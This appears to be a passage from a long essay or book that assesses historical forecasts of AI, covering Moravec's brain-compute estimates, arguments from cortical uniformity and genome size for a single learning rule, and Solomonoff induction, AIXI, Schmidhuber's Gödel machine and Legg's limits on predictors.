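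Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) contains no such forecast. In it, he expected a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain before 2010, and machines equal to humans within forty years, by about 2028. In the opening sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he says that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years". In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's version uncharitable and probably a misreading, and it does misread the book.

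Moravec did once predict human-level AI by 2010, but he did so in 1978, and from the pace of evolution instead of the retina. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) divided the evolution of intelligence into three steps of about 300 million years each: from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from those to people. Technology seemed to be taking steps of about thirty years, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. "By analogy", he wrote, "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010."

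Moravec also gave other dates, so whether he was right depends on which one is used. In the 1978 version of *Today's Computers*, he supposed that machines able to think as well as people might begin to appear in ten years if software kept pace with hardware. In the 1998 commentary, he spoke of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he put the arrival of a robot with human intellectual abilities at 2040.

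Moravec's hardware forecast for 2010 came true early. He reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, and that by 2004 the system had run at over 10 trillion operations a second. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, which is too late.

### A lifetime of thinking and a training run

Moravec's figure is for running a mind. The simplest way to guess how much computation it takes to train one is to add up the operations a brain performs over a lifetime. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain has performed about 10²³ by its early thirties. Kurzweil's figure gives 2 × 10²⁵.

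Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. GLM-5 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, but the first phase of its training covered 28.5 trillion tokens, so that phase took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

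| Training run | Operations | Time at Moravec's rate | Time at Kurzweil's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, $100 version (2025) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 days | half an hour |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 3 lifetimes | 6 months |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 7 × 10²⁴ | 70 lifetimes | a third of a lifetime |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 lifetimes | 25 lifetimes |

If Moravec's figure were right and today's methods learned as efficiently as a person, GPT-3 would have been about as capable as an adult. It was far less capable, and the comparison doesn't establish why. The brain may learn more from each operation, or evolution may have already supplied much of what a person would otherwise have to learn. The brain may also do far more computing than Moravec thought, and by Kurzweil's figure GPT-3 had only the equivalent of an infant's experience.

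Yudkowsky recalls someone calculating that all the brains in our ancestry performed about 10⁴³ operations in total. Every training run in the table is far below that. The computation in all of evolution is 10²⁰ times that in one lifetime, a range so wide that a forecaster could fit almost any date inside it.

Running a model seems to take less computing power than Moravec estimated for the brain. A language model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so GLM-5 writing 50 tokens a second performs about 4 trillion operations a second, about a twenty-fifth of his estimate. The comparison is imperfect because GLM-5 works only with text, while a large part of the brain handles vision and movement. But leading AI companies use more computing power than hobbyists mostly to train models and serve millions of users at once, and producing a single train of thought takes much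 less.

### Factory training and household robots

Moravec did foresee that programs would be trained on different computers from the ones that ran them. He wrote in 1998 that one robot's learning can be copied to another, whereas an animal has to learn for itself. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to work through large sets of training data under human supervision. The manufacturer would then copy the resulting programs and "arrays of settings" into huge numbers of robots. Companies now do much the same when they train a model once and run many copies of it. Moravec had also noticed that learning replaced hand-built methods as computers got faster. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. By the time computers passed 100 MIPS, such programs had begun to learn from examples.

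However, he underestimated the computing power needed for training. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his estimate for a brain would have taken about 160 years to train Grok 4.

Moravec also failed to apply the point about copying to his own economics. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, but whoever made one could copy it. David Villa argued similarly in the 1998 commentary that an expensive first machine could lead to very cheap ones. Moravec replied that the project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody with that much money saw enough need for it. That was true in 1998. He expected the money to come eventually from a mass market in household robots, but much of it has come from companies building language models.

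The order in which machines would acquire skills is where he went furthest wrong. *Rise of the Robots* sets out four generations:

- By 2010, robots with 5,000 MIPS and the mind of a lizard would do almost any simple chore.
- Robots with 100,000 MIPS, like mice, would learn from reward and punishment.
- At 5 million MIPS, like monkeys, they would rehearse actions in simulations of the world.
- Only at 100 million MIPS, by about 2040, would they reason abstractly and generalise.

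Machines actually learned to write software and prove new theorems when getting robots to tidy an unfamiliar home was still a research problem. Moravec had more reason than most to expect this. He often pointed out that arithmetic is easy for computers and seeing is hard, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect our eyes and hardly any to perfect our arithmetic. His 1998 paper compared advancing computers to a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally the peaks of movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. That order fits events better than his four generations do, except that machines could converse fluently much earlier than he expected.

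*Rise of the Robots* also says it would count against its argument if robots still lacked a skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Its prediction of lizard-level robots by 2010 is an early version of that test. Desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS well before then, but no robot that could do almost any simple chore appeared on schedule. Speed alone was clearly not enough, although this does not show that the missing part was something computers cannot do.

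### Is the brain the right yardstick?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI and its risks since the 1990s, thinks forecasters should discard such estimates. In his account, the arrival date depends on the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody has a graph of the other two, and an error in either is enough to ruin the forecast. Yudkowsky compares the method to predicting AI's arrival from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

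He also thinks a mind could obviously run on less computing than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once that a chip can do quickly one after another. A chip can also imitate an imprecise calculation with far fewer resources than neurons need to perform a precise one. These arguments suggest that the brain is a poor guide to the minimum computing a mind needs, but they do not establish how much the first successful design will need.

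The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that forecasters should focus mostly on computing, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. He added that much of the progress in software consisted of learning to exploit faster machines. Chess experiments mentioned in the same discussion partly supported his view. Matching the computer champion of 1995 would have taken about 50 times less spending on computing with modern software, and over 1,000 times less with modern hardware. But the comparison depends on the level of play being matched, because the old programs could hardly reach modern standards however much computing they had.

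Holden Karnofsky also replied, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). Much of Yudkowsky's essay criticizes a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which combined several brain-based estimates. Karnofsky objected that most of the criticism concerned assumptions the report explicitly does not make. He had already argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that such estimates can help limit the range of dates without picking one.

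Later evidence does not fully support either side. Yudkowsky was right that matching the brain's speed would not by itself produce a mind, since supercomputers had passed Moravec's 1988 figure by 2004 and could not hold a conversation. But a forecaster who ignored hardware would have had little reason to expect the AI progress of the 2020s, and Moravec's focus on hardware gave him one. He deserves a good deal of credit for thinking that AI was waiting mainly for much faster computers when many of his colleagues expected it to take centuries, but less for his date. If machines equal people by about 2028, as *Mind Children* expected, it will be partly because two of his mistakes cancelled out. He greatly underestimated both how much computing training would take and how much companies would pay for it.

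## Inferring one learning rule from the cortex and the genome

Moravec used the brain to estimate how much computing power intelligence needs, while other researchers used it to infer what kind of algorithm intelligence needs. If a single learning rule produces most of human intelligence, they reasoned, one might be enough for a machine too. Their two main arguments drew on the anatomy of the brain and the size of the genome.

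### A cortex that looks alike everywhere

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and people depend on it for seeing, hearing, planning and speaking. In 1978 the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it consists of one kind of small circuit repeated many times over. Others built the following argument on his proposal:

1. The areas for vision, hearing, touch and language look much alike under a microscope. Each has about six layers, with similar cells and similar connections.
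2. Similar circuits probably do similar processing, so the areas differ mainly in the signals they receive.
3. An area that receives a different kind of signal early in life should therefore learn to handle it, and in some experiments this has happened.
4. One learning rule may therefore serve the whole cortex, and a programmer who found it could apply it to any kind of data.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, popularized the argument. Hawkins and Blakeslee's *On Intelligence* (2004) states that all parts of the neocortex "work on the same principles". Hawkins called Mountcastle's paper the Rosetta stone of neuroscience and credited it with the idea of a common algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only that the circuits do similar processing. The objection is fair, because two areas could process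 signals in similar ways but have different rules for changing their connections.

Another of Hawkins's reasons, reported in Mind Matters (2021), was that the human neocortex expanded within a few million years, probably too quickly for evolution to discover several complex new abilities. Making more copies of an existing circuit would have been much easier.

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether a standard cortical circuit exists. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes how the cortex develops from a layered sheet that has common features throughout. Genes then mark out regions, and nerve activity helps form structures specific to each, such as the clusters of cells in a mouse's touch area that each serve one whisker. This suggests that the regions share a starting point but also have a good deal of specialized design.

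### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The best evidence that one area of the cortex can do another's work came from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) compared six rewired ferrets with eleven normal ones. One day after the rewired ferrets were born, the researchers cut off the sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. They also destroyed one of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

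When the ferrets were adults, the team showed them striped patterns at different angles and recorded the response. Cells in a normal visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and cells that respond to the same angle sit together, forming a map. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were just as selective, but their map was cruder, with only a quarter the density of points where patches for all the angles meet. The wiring within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 patches of connected cells, the same number as in visual cortex, compared with four in normal auditory cortex.

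A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use this input. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light shown only to the normal side. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for light. The ferrets could also distinguish some stripe widths using the rewired side, though less sharply than with a normal visual pathway.

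Sur himself was cautious about what this meant for patients, and Bioprocess Online (2000) quotes him as saying that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice". Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, go much further and deny that cortex ever takes on a truly new function. They accept that the ferrets used their auditory cortex to detect those lights, because the animals largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed it. But detecting a light is a very basic task that doesn't require a map of angles. The auditory and visual cortex also have similar layouts, and nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

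Strokes around the time of birth are a more natural test. If any healthy patch of young cortex could learn any job, babies who have them should recover well, yet most have lifelong disabilities. Some develop normal language after damage to the left hemisphere, using the matching areas on the right, but Makin and Krakauer point out that those areas already help with language in healthy people.

Their explanation of the ferret results is that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get. This counts against the idea that parts of the cortex can freely swap functions, but it supports the view that seeing and hearing rely on a common method. The ferret results give moderate support to a common rule for the senses and very little to one for planning or language.

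### Too little DNA for a wiring diagram

The second argument compares the information in our genes with the information in our brains. Moravec gave a short version in 1998. An insect has about a hundred thousand neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits, or roughly 3,000 bits per neuron. It takes 17 bits to pick out one neuron in a hundred thousand, so the genome could list well over a hundred connections for each neuron. A person has 100 billion neurons and a genome of only a few billion bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per neuron. Moravec concluded that our brains start out largely as regular structures and that learning then shapes them.

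Michael Nielsen worked out a longer version of this argument in Neural Networks and Deep Learning, starting from the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. Nielsen assumed half, or 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English. He then compared this with the brain's 100 trillion connections, allowing ten numbers to describe each one.

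| What is being described | Bits |
|---|---|
| Human–chimpanzee difference, share assumed for the brain | 125 million |
| Human–chimpanzee difference, total | 250 million |
| Whole human genome | 6 billion |
| Brain connections, at one bit each | 100 trillion |
| Brain connections, at ten numbers each | about 70 quadrillion |

By Nielsen's count, the genetic description is about half a billion times smaller than the wiring diagram. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets only the genes that distinguish us from chimpanzees against the whole human brain, most of which we share with them. Using the entire genome reduces the ratio to about ten million. Even at one bit per connection, the genome is more than 10,000 times too small to list our connections one by one, so it must contain rules for growing them.

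Nielsen's allowance of 125 million bits for the brain, or about 16 megabytes, doesn't imply that there are only a few rules. It is nearly fifty times the size of the code for *nanochat*, Karpathy's complete recipe for a small chatbot. A thousand mechanisms could share it and each have room for nearly 400 lines of code, about twice the length of microgpt. Someone who thinks the mind is a collection of many different devices can therefore accept all of Nielsen's arithmetic. Nielsen didn't think the arithmetic settled the matter either. He said that most of those bits might be fine-tuning of minor details, which would leave a much smaller core.

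It also doesn't follow that learning supplies whatever the genes leave out. The retina has about 100 million neurons, but they are of only five main kinds, arranged in a repeating pattern. A short set of instructions can produce such a structure without any experience of the world. The small genome shows that the brain's initial wiring has a short description, but it doesn't show that the brain starts out blank.

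### What evolution has already learned

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues against the idea that the brain starts as a blank slate. He agrees that the genome is far too small to specify every connection, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. But he points out that animals can do a lot with little or no practice. Spiders hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. They have no time to learn these skills by trial and error, so evolution must have found wiring rules that provide most of them in advance. Zador therefore thinks that training an artificial network from scratch has to supply some of what animals get from evolution, as well as what they learn in a single lifetime.

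Zador and his colleagues Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov later tested whether skills could fit through such a bottleneck. They trained an ordinary neural network on a task, then trained a much smaller network to act as its genome. The small network took labels for any two neurons in the large one and had to output the strength of the connection between them. They then used it to build a new copy of the large network. In results published in 2024, they compressed several standard networks by factors of hundreds or more, and the copies could perform close to the level of the originals before any training. On harder problems, the compressed wiring also helped the copies learn related tasks.

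These experiments used small artificial networks, so they provide little evidence about how much of human thinking is innate. But they show that a description far too small to list every connection can still pass on a specific skill. A small genome therefore doesn't imply that skills must be learned from experience.

Zador's objection is less damaging to the claim that a simple training method can work in a machine, because a developer who lacks the results of evolution can try to make up for them with more data. But the objection does undermine the idea, which Turing had more or less assumed, that a machine with a simple rule and a blank memory would learn as quickly as a baby.

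### Three bets on a common rule

Some researchers built their careers on this kind of reasoning. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and the other connectionists behind *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) wanted to explain thinking with networks of simple units that learn. They considered the objection that rats have the same sort of network, yet people are much smarter. They answered that people have far more cortex, and also live among other people and the tools for thinking that a culture provides. This roughly describes why GPT-3 outdid its predecessors, with parameters in place of cortex and text in place of culture.

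The connectionists' most important contribution was backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in the same year. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had used it to train networks to pronounce English text and read handwritten postcodes, and they still use it to train today's models. Although these networks were meant to be brain-like, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams warned that backpropagation, in its form at the time, was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

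Hawkins wanted to find the algorithm the brain actually uses. In 1980 he proposed that Intel start a research group on the brain, but its chief scientist thought nobody would work out how brains function in the foreseeable future. He found no more interest at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and the university rejected his application in 1981. He went on to make his money in handheld computers. In 2002 he set up a neuroscience institute, and in 2005 he co-founded the company Numenta to turn his theory into software.

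Hawkins and Blakeslee held that the cortex stores a model of the world in memory and uses it to predict what will happen next, and that prediction is the crux of intelligence. This looks very good now that predicting the next token has produced the most capable machines yet. They also expected machines to surpass people at physics and mathematics far sooner than anyone could build the walking, talking robots of fiction. On mathematics and walking, this was a better guess than Moravec's four generations of robots, although machines learned to talk sooner than Hawkins and Blakeslee expected. But they also insisted that more computing power would not be enough, and that simple neural networks would fail until researchers understood what the brain does. Neural networks have succeeded even though researchers still lack that understanding.

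Numenta's software learned continuously from streams of data and was used to spot anomalies, such as odd readings from a computer server. It never came close to matching deep learning at vision or language. The company later worked on making transformers run more efficiently, while Hawkins's group continued with a revised theory in which thousands of cortical columns each build a model and vote. In a discussion that Microsoft published, Numenta's Subutai Ahmad contrasted language models with the brain, which learns continuously. Hawkins may still be right about the cortex, but two decades of work on his theory have not produced a general learner.

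Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, credited Hawkins with reviving his interest in the idea of a single learning rule. Around 2011 he was telling students about the rewired ferrets and what he called the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. In 2011 he also helped to start Google Brain, to see what very large networks could do. In its best-known early experiment, from 2012, the project used 16,000 processor cores for three days to train a network with a billion connections on ten million images from YouTube. Nobody had labelled the images, but one of the network's units came to respond strongly to cat faces.

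Ng's training method did not last. Later in 2012, a network from Hinton's group in Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using backpropagation, labelled pictures and two gaming graphics cards. Ng's bet on large general learners did much better. Researchers at Google Brain helped design the transformer in 2017.

### A general learner from somewhere else

Engineers have since repeated something like the ferret experiment many times with transformers. Transformers were designed for translating text, but they also learn from pictures cut into small squares, recorded speech and protein sequences. Each kind of data has to be turned into vectors in a different way, much as the ferrets needed surgery, but the learning works the same way. Anyone who inferred from the cortex that a single method could handle many kinds of data was right about machines. The argument from the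 cortex deserves real credit, because this result would have seemed much less likely to someone who expected each ability to need its own machinery.

It deserves much less credit for showing where to look. Some ideas in AI did come from biology. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the artificial neuron to a 1943 description of brain cells as on-off logic devices. Antikythera's *Ourselves* adds that the visual cortex directly inspired convolutional networks, the kind that won the 2012 contest. But nobody found the transformer by working out what the six layers of the cortex do. This also bears on Shane Legg's expectation that neuroscience would help supply the missing algorithms.

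Some neuroscientists now think AI research informs neuroscience more than the reverse. Somers (2025), in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, reports Doris Tsao's view that machine learning has revealed more about the essence of intelligence than neuroscience has. Dean Buonomano argued in The Transmitter (2025) that AI would probably keep succeeding while becoming less like the brain. Neither view is evidence about whether the cortex uses one learning rule, because AI can succeed without working as the brain does.

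### Is the brain's own method still waiting?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the original inference was sound and that the field has not found the algorithm it pointed to. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and there are dozens of conflicting theories about what their layers do. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which came from a small genome and had evolved little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack, and that developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and labour.

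Byrnes's position leaves some room for Zador's. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* quotes his estimate that over 90% of the brain by volume exists to run algorithms that learn from scratch, leaving the rest for evolved instincts and drives. He also argues that brains do more than imitate, citing children who grew up without a grammatical language and created one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. But this example can be read at least as easily as a sign that evolution has prepared children for grammar, which would mean they don't learn it entirely from scratch.

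Byrnes guesses that the missing method could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He also thinks that once the method began to look relevant to general intelligence, making it superhuman might take no more than 30 person-years of work.

Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* raised several objections. One suggested that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a large predictive model, and that language models mainly lack the equivalent of the older brain structures beneath it. Another pointed out that several rival designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than the choice of algorithm. A third saw no reason to expect a breakthrough soon in a field as old as neuroscience. On the other side, a commenter estimated that the cost of as much computing as a human lifetime of thought had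 fallen to about $200,000, so far more people can now afford to look for the algorithm.

Byrnes explained why nobody had found the method despite the rewards by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproved since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs, he argued, look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like programming libraries or search engines. The Navier–Stokes proof from OpenAI's internal model is evidence against that expectation. If language models can produce new mathematics, they may also help find a better learning algorithm, in which case the people who bet on scale would have reached Byrnes's method through language models.

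The uniform cortex and the small genome make it plausible that a more efficient learner exists, since a brain learns from far less text than a language model does. They don't show that such a learner is simple enough for a small group to stumble on, because the parts that make the brain efficient may have taken evolution hundreds of millions of years to develop. Byrnes expects general intelligence in "probably 5–25 years", a range that runs to 2050. He also doubts that language models will ever found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, a claim that could be proved wrong much sooner.

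## Deriving a short program from the theory of prediction

The arguments from the cortex and the genome relied on the fact that people seem to have a general learning method. In the early 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out, without relying on biology, what the best possible predictor would do. His answer fits on one line. Forty years later, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, extended the idea from prediction to action. They believed that general AI now had a sound mathematical theory, whose one serious drawback was the amount of computing it needed.

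### Every program gets a vote

Any data can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its influence. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for a string x, which in words is:

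M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Suppose the data so far are 010101, and pretend that only three programs fit. The lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 8 bits | 64/16,384 | 0 |
| Write 010101, then 0s for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 0 |
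| Write 010101, then 1s for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 |

The predictor gives 0 a probability of 65/66, or about 98.5%. If the next bit is 0, the third program is eliminated, and the prediction for the bit after that depends on the weights of the other two. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, in which simple explanations get the most weight but every explanation that fits the data is kept.

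The predictor also has a limited budget for mistakes. Suppose the shortest program for the whole sequence is K bits long. That program always fits the data, so M never falls below 2^−K. But M cannot exceed the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that came up, and every wrong guess at least halves that product. It can therefore guess wrong at most K times. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the matching limit on total error, where the error at each step is 1 minus the probability given to the right bit:

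total error ≤ K × ln 2

For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, that means at most 1,000 wrong guesses and a total error of at most 693, even if the sequence never ends. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that Solomonoff did not prove a similar bound for sequences that involve chance until 14 years after he published the theory.

A program's length depends on the programming language. A translator of fixed length can convert one general language into another, so the choice of language changes K by at most a constant. That constant can matter a great deal when data is limited, but it stops mattering once there is enough. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls this the theory's main limitation, because one could pick a language that makes almost anything count as simple.

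Nobody can build the exact predictor. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually write a matching string, and some programs run forever without writing anything more. Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of these. A computer can approach M from below by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to determine how close the approximation is.

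### An agent in one equation

Hutter's AIXI turns the predictor into an agent, a system that acts, perceives what happens and receives rewards. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) writes its choice of action at time t, looking m steps ahead, essentially as:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(ρ) 2^−K(ρ) ρ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each ρ is a possible environment, which gives the probability of perceptions x if the agent takes actions a. K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, so the last sum is Solomonoff's weighted vote again. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards. Each remaining Σ averages over what the agent might perceive at one step, and each max picks the best action at that step. "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest result.

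In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI assumes nothing about its environment except that a program could compute the probabilities. He also pointed out that unlimited computing power alone would make perfect chess trivial, but not AI problems such as driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody had stated those problems precisely. He offered AIXI as a precise statement of the AI problem.

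AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no procedure is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choice, even if it can keep revising its answer, although one can settle on a choice almost as good. Hutter's remedy was AIXItl, a version that performs better than any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most time t. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l, and for l = 1,000, or about 125 characters of code, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹.

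### Searching through all programs

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) predicted that "the future will belong to universal or near-universal learners". He thought faster hardware had made it time to search the space of all programs, instead of the limited space of mappings that ordinary feedforward neural networks offer. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, he described a field moving from heuristics, or rules of thumb that happen to work, to a formal science. He wrote that theorems are "for eternity", while this year's heuristics are replaced by better ones next year.

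Leonid Levin introduced the basic search method in 1973. It tries all programs in parallel and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a 20-bit program could solve a problem in one second, the search would take about 2²⁰ seconds, or twelve days, and for a 40-bit program about 35,000 years. Hutter found a search for all well-defined problems that is nearly as fast as the best possible program, apart from a fixed delay that may be enormous. Schmidhuber said that such results could be viewed as "academic exercises".

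Schmidhuber's own improvement, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, stored its solutions so that later searches could reuse them. It first learned to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it used parts of that solution to find a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. It solved the puzzle for up to 30 disks, which takes about a billion moves. This was real transfer between tasks, but the tasks were closely related, and Schmidhuber had chosen their order and the starting instructions.

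The most ambitious design was the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. It starts with any working problem solver, a formal description of its own hardware and software, and a measure of success. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of its code would bring more success than leaving the code alone, and it makes the change once it finds one. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to look for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber called each change globally optimal. The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and memory, and that may rule out nearly all improvements to a program that deals with the real world. Programmers and coding agents, by contrast, usually test a change to see whether it helps.

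In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber conceded that no practical Gödel machine existed and instead recommended recurrent neural networks, whose connections loop back and give them a memory. Such a network can in principle compute anything a computer can, so training it by gradient descent is also a search through programs, with the gradient giving the direction of each step. His preferred kind, long short-term memory (LSTM), learned from strings of up to ten a's, ten b's and ten c's to handle strings with 1,000 of each. LSTMs later became a standard tool for speech and translation, until the transformer displaced them.

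His dismissal of networks that take a fixed window of past inputs held up less well. He wrote that they would fail on anything longer than the window, and that large windows needed "unacceptable numbers of free parameters". Transformers use a fixed window, but they apply the same attention tables at every position, so widening it adds few parameters. Companies also proved willing to pay for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

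### 2015, 2031 and 2040

Schmidhuber based his dates on the history of computing. In 2003 he listed what he considered its greatest moments: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable computer about two centuries later, the work of Gödel, Turing and Zuse a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990, after another half-century. Each gap was about half the one before, which put the next radical change in 2015, 25 years after the Web. Continuing to halve the gaps leads to an "Omega point" in about 2040, when they shrink to nothing. He called the extrapolation naive and driven by wishful thinking, but was "confident" that any upheaval in 2015 would involve universal learning algorithms and search in the style of the Gödel machine.

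In 2006 Schmidhuber extended the pattern back 40,000 years and put the Omega point between 2030 and 2040 in one paper and around 2040 in the other. He asked whether practical Gödel machines would have started a runaway evolution of self-improving "superminds" by 2031, but did not predict it. He raised the best objection himself, which is that people may remember recent events in more detail, so history would seem to speed up at any date. A historian in 1525 could have noted that printing began in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America came 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber added that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the Omega point.

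The date of 2015 looks good, since deep learning was taking over AI between the image contest of 2012 and the transformer of 2017. But neither universal program search nor Gödel machines contributed to this, so he was wrong about the one thing he was confident about. The pattern also deserves little credit for hitting the right decade, because it was drawn from four hand-picked events. He did better with a forecast he called trivial, that by 2031 "non-universal but nevertheless rather general" problem solvers would outdo most people in many fields of commercial interest. They already do so in programming and mathematics.

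### A sequence that defeats any predictor

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, written at IDSIA in 2006, proves that no predictor that computers can run is both almost as powerful and almost as simple as Solomonoff's.

For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every bit. A short addition to the predictor's own program generates this sequence. The new program runs the predictor to get its guess at the next bit, writes the opposite bit, feeds that bit back to the predictor, and repeats these steps forever. Since the program is just the predictor plus an instruction to flip its answers, the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it received, the sequence it always gets wrong is the simple alternating sequence 101010…

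Now suppose a predictor can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. The sequence that defeats it must then need a program longer than n bits. Since this sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor, the predictor must be about n bits long or more. Legg concluded that very powerful computable predictors are necessarily complex, even with unlimited data and computing. Solomonoff's predictor is an exception only because it is incomputable, so no program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction.

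This would refute the claim that a simple method is enough if general intelligence meant learning every sequence up to some high complexity, but people cannot do that either. Legg also proved a result that supports the claim, which is that one small, fixed program can eventually learn any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one that reproduces the data. Only sequences that take extremely long to compute therefore require a complex predictor, and a learner is unlikely to need those. The small program is impractical, though, because after 100 bits of data it would already need up to 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, about 10³⁴ times as many as it took to train Grok 4.

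Legg measures a predictor's complexity before it sees the sequence, and the extra complexity his theorem requires is information that the sequence itself cannot teach. A language model gets almost everything in its parameters from data, so the theorem applies to the short training program. It is therefore not quite right to say that deep learning obeys the theorem by moving the complexity into the trained model. The theorem implies that there will always be some fairly simple sequence that the training program cannot learn to predict, but this limit is harmless. For example, anyone could write a program that runs a language model and always picks the token the model rates least likely, but nobody needs to predict the resulting gibberish.

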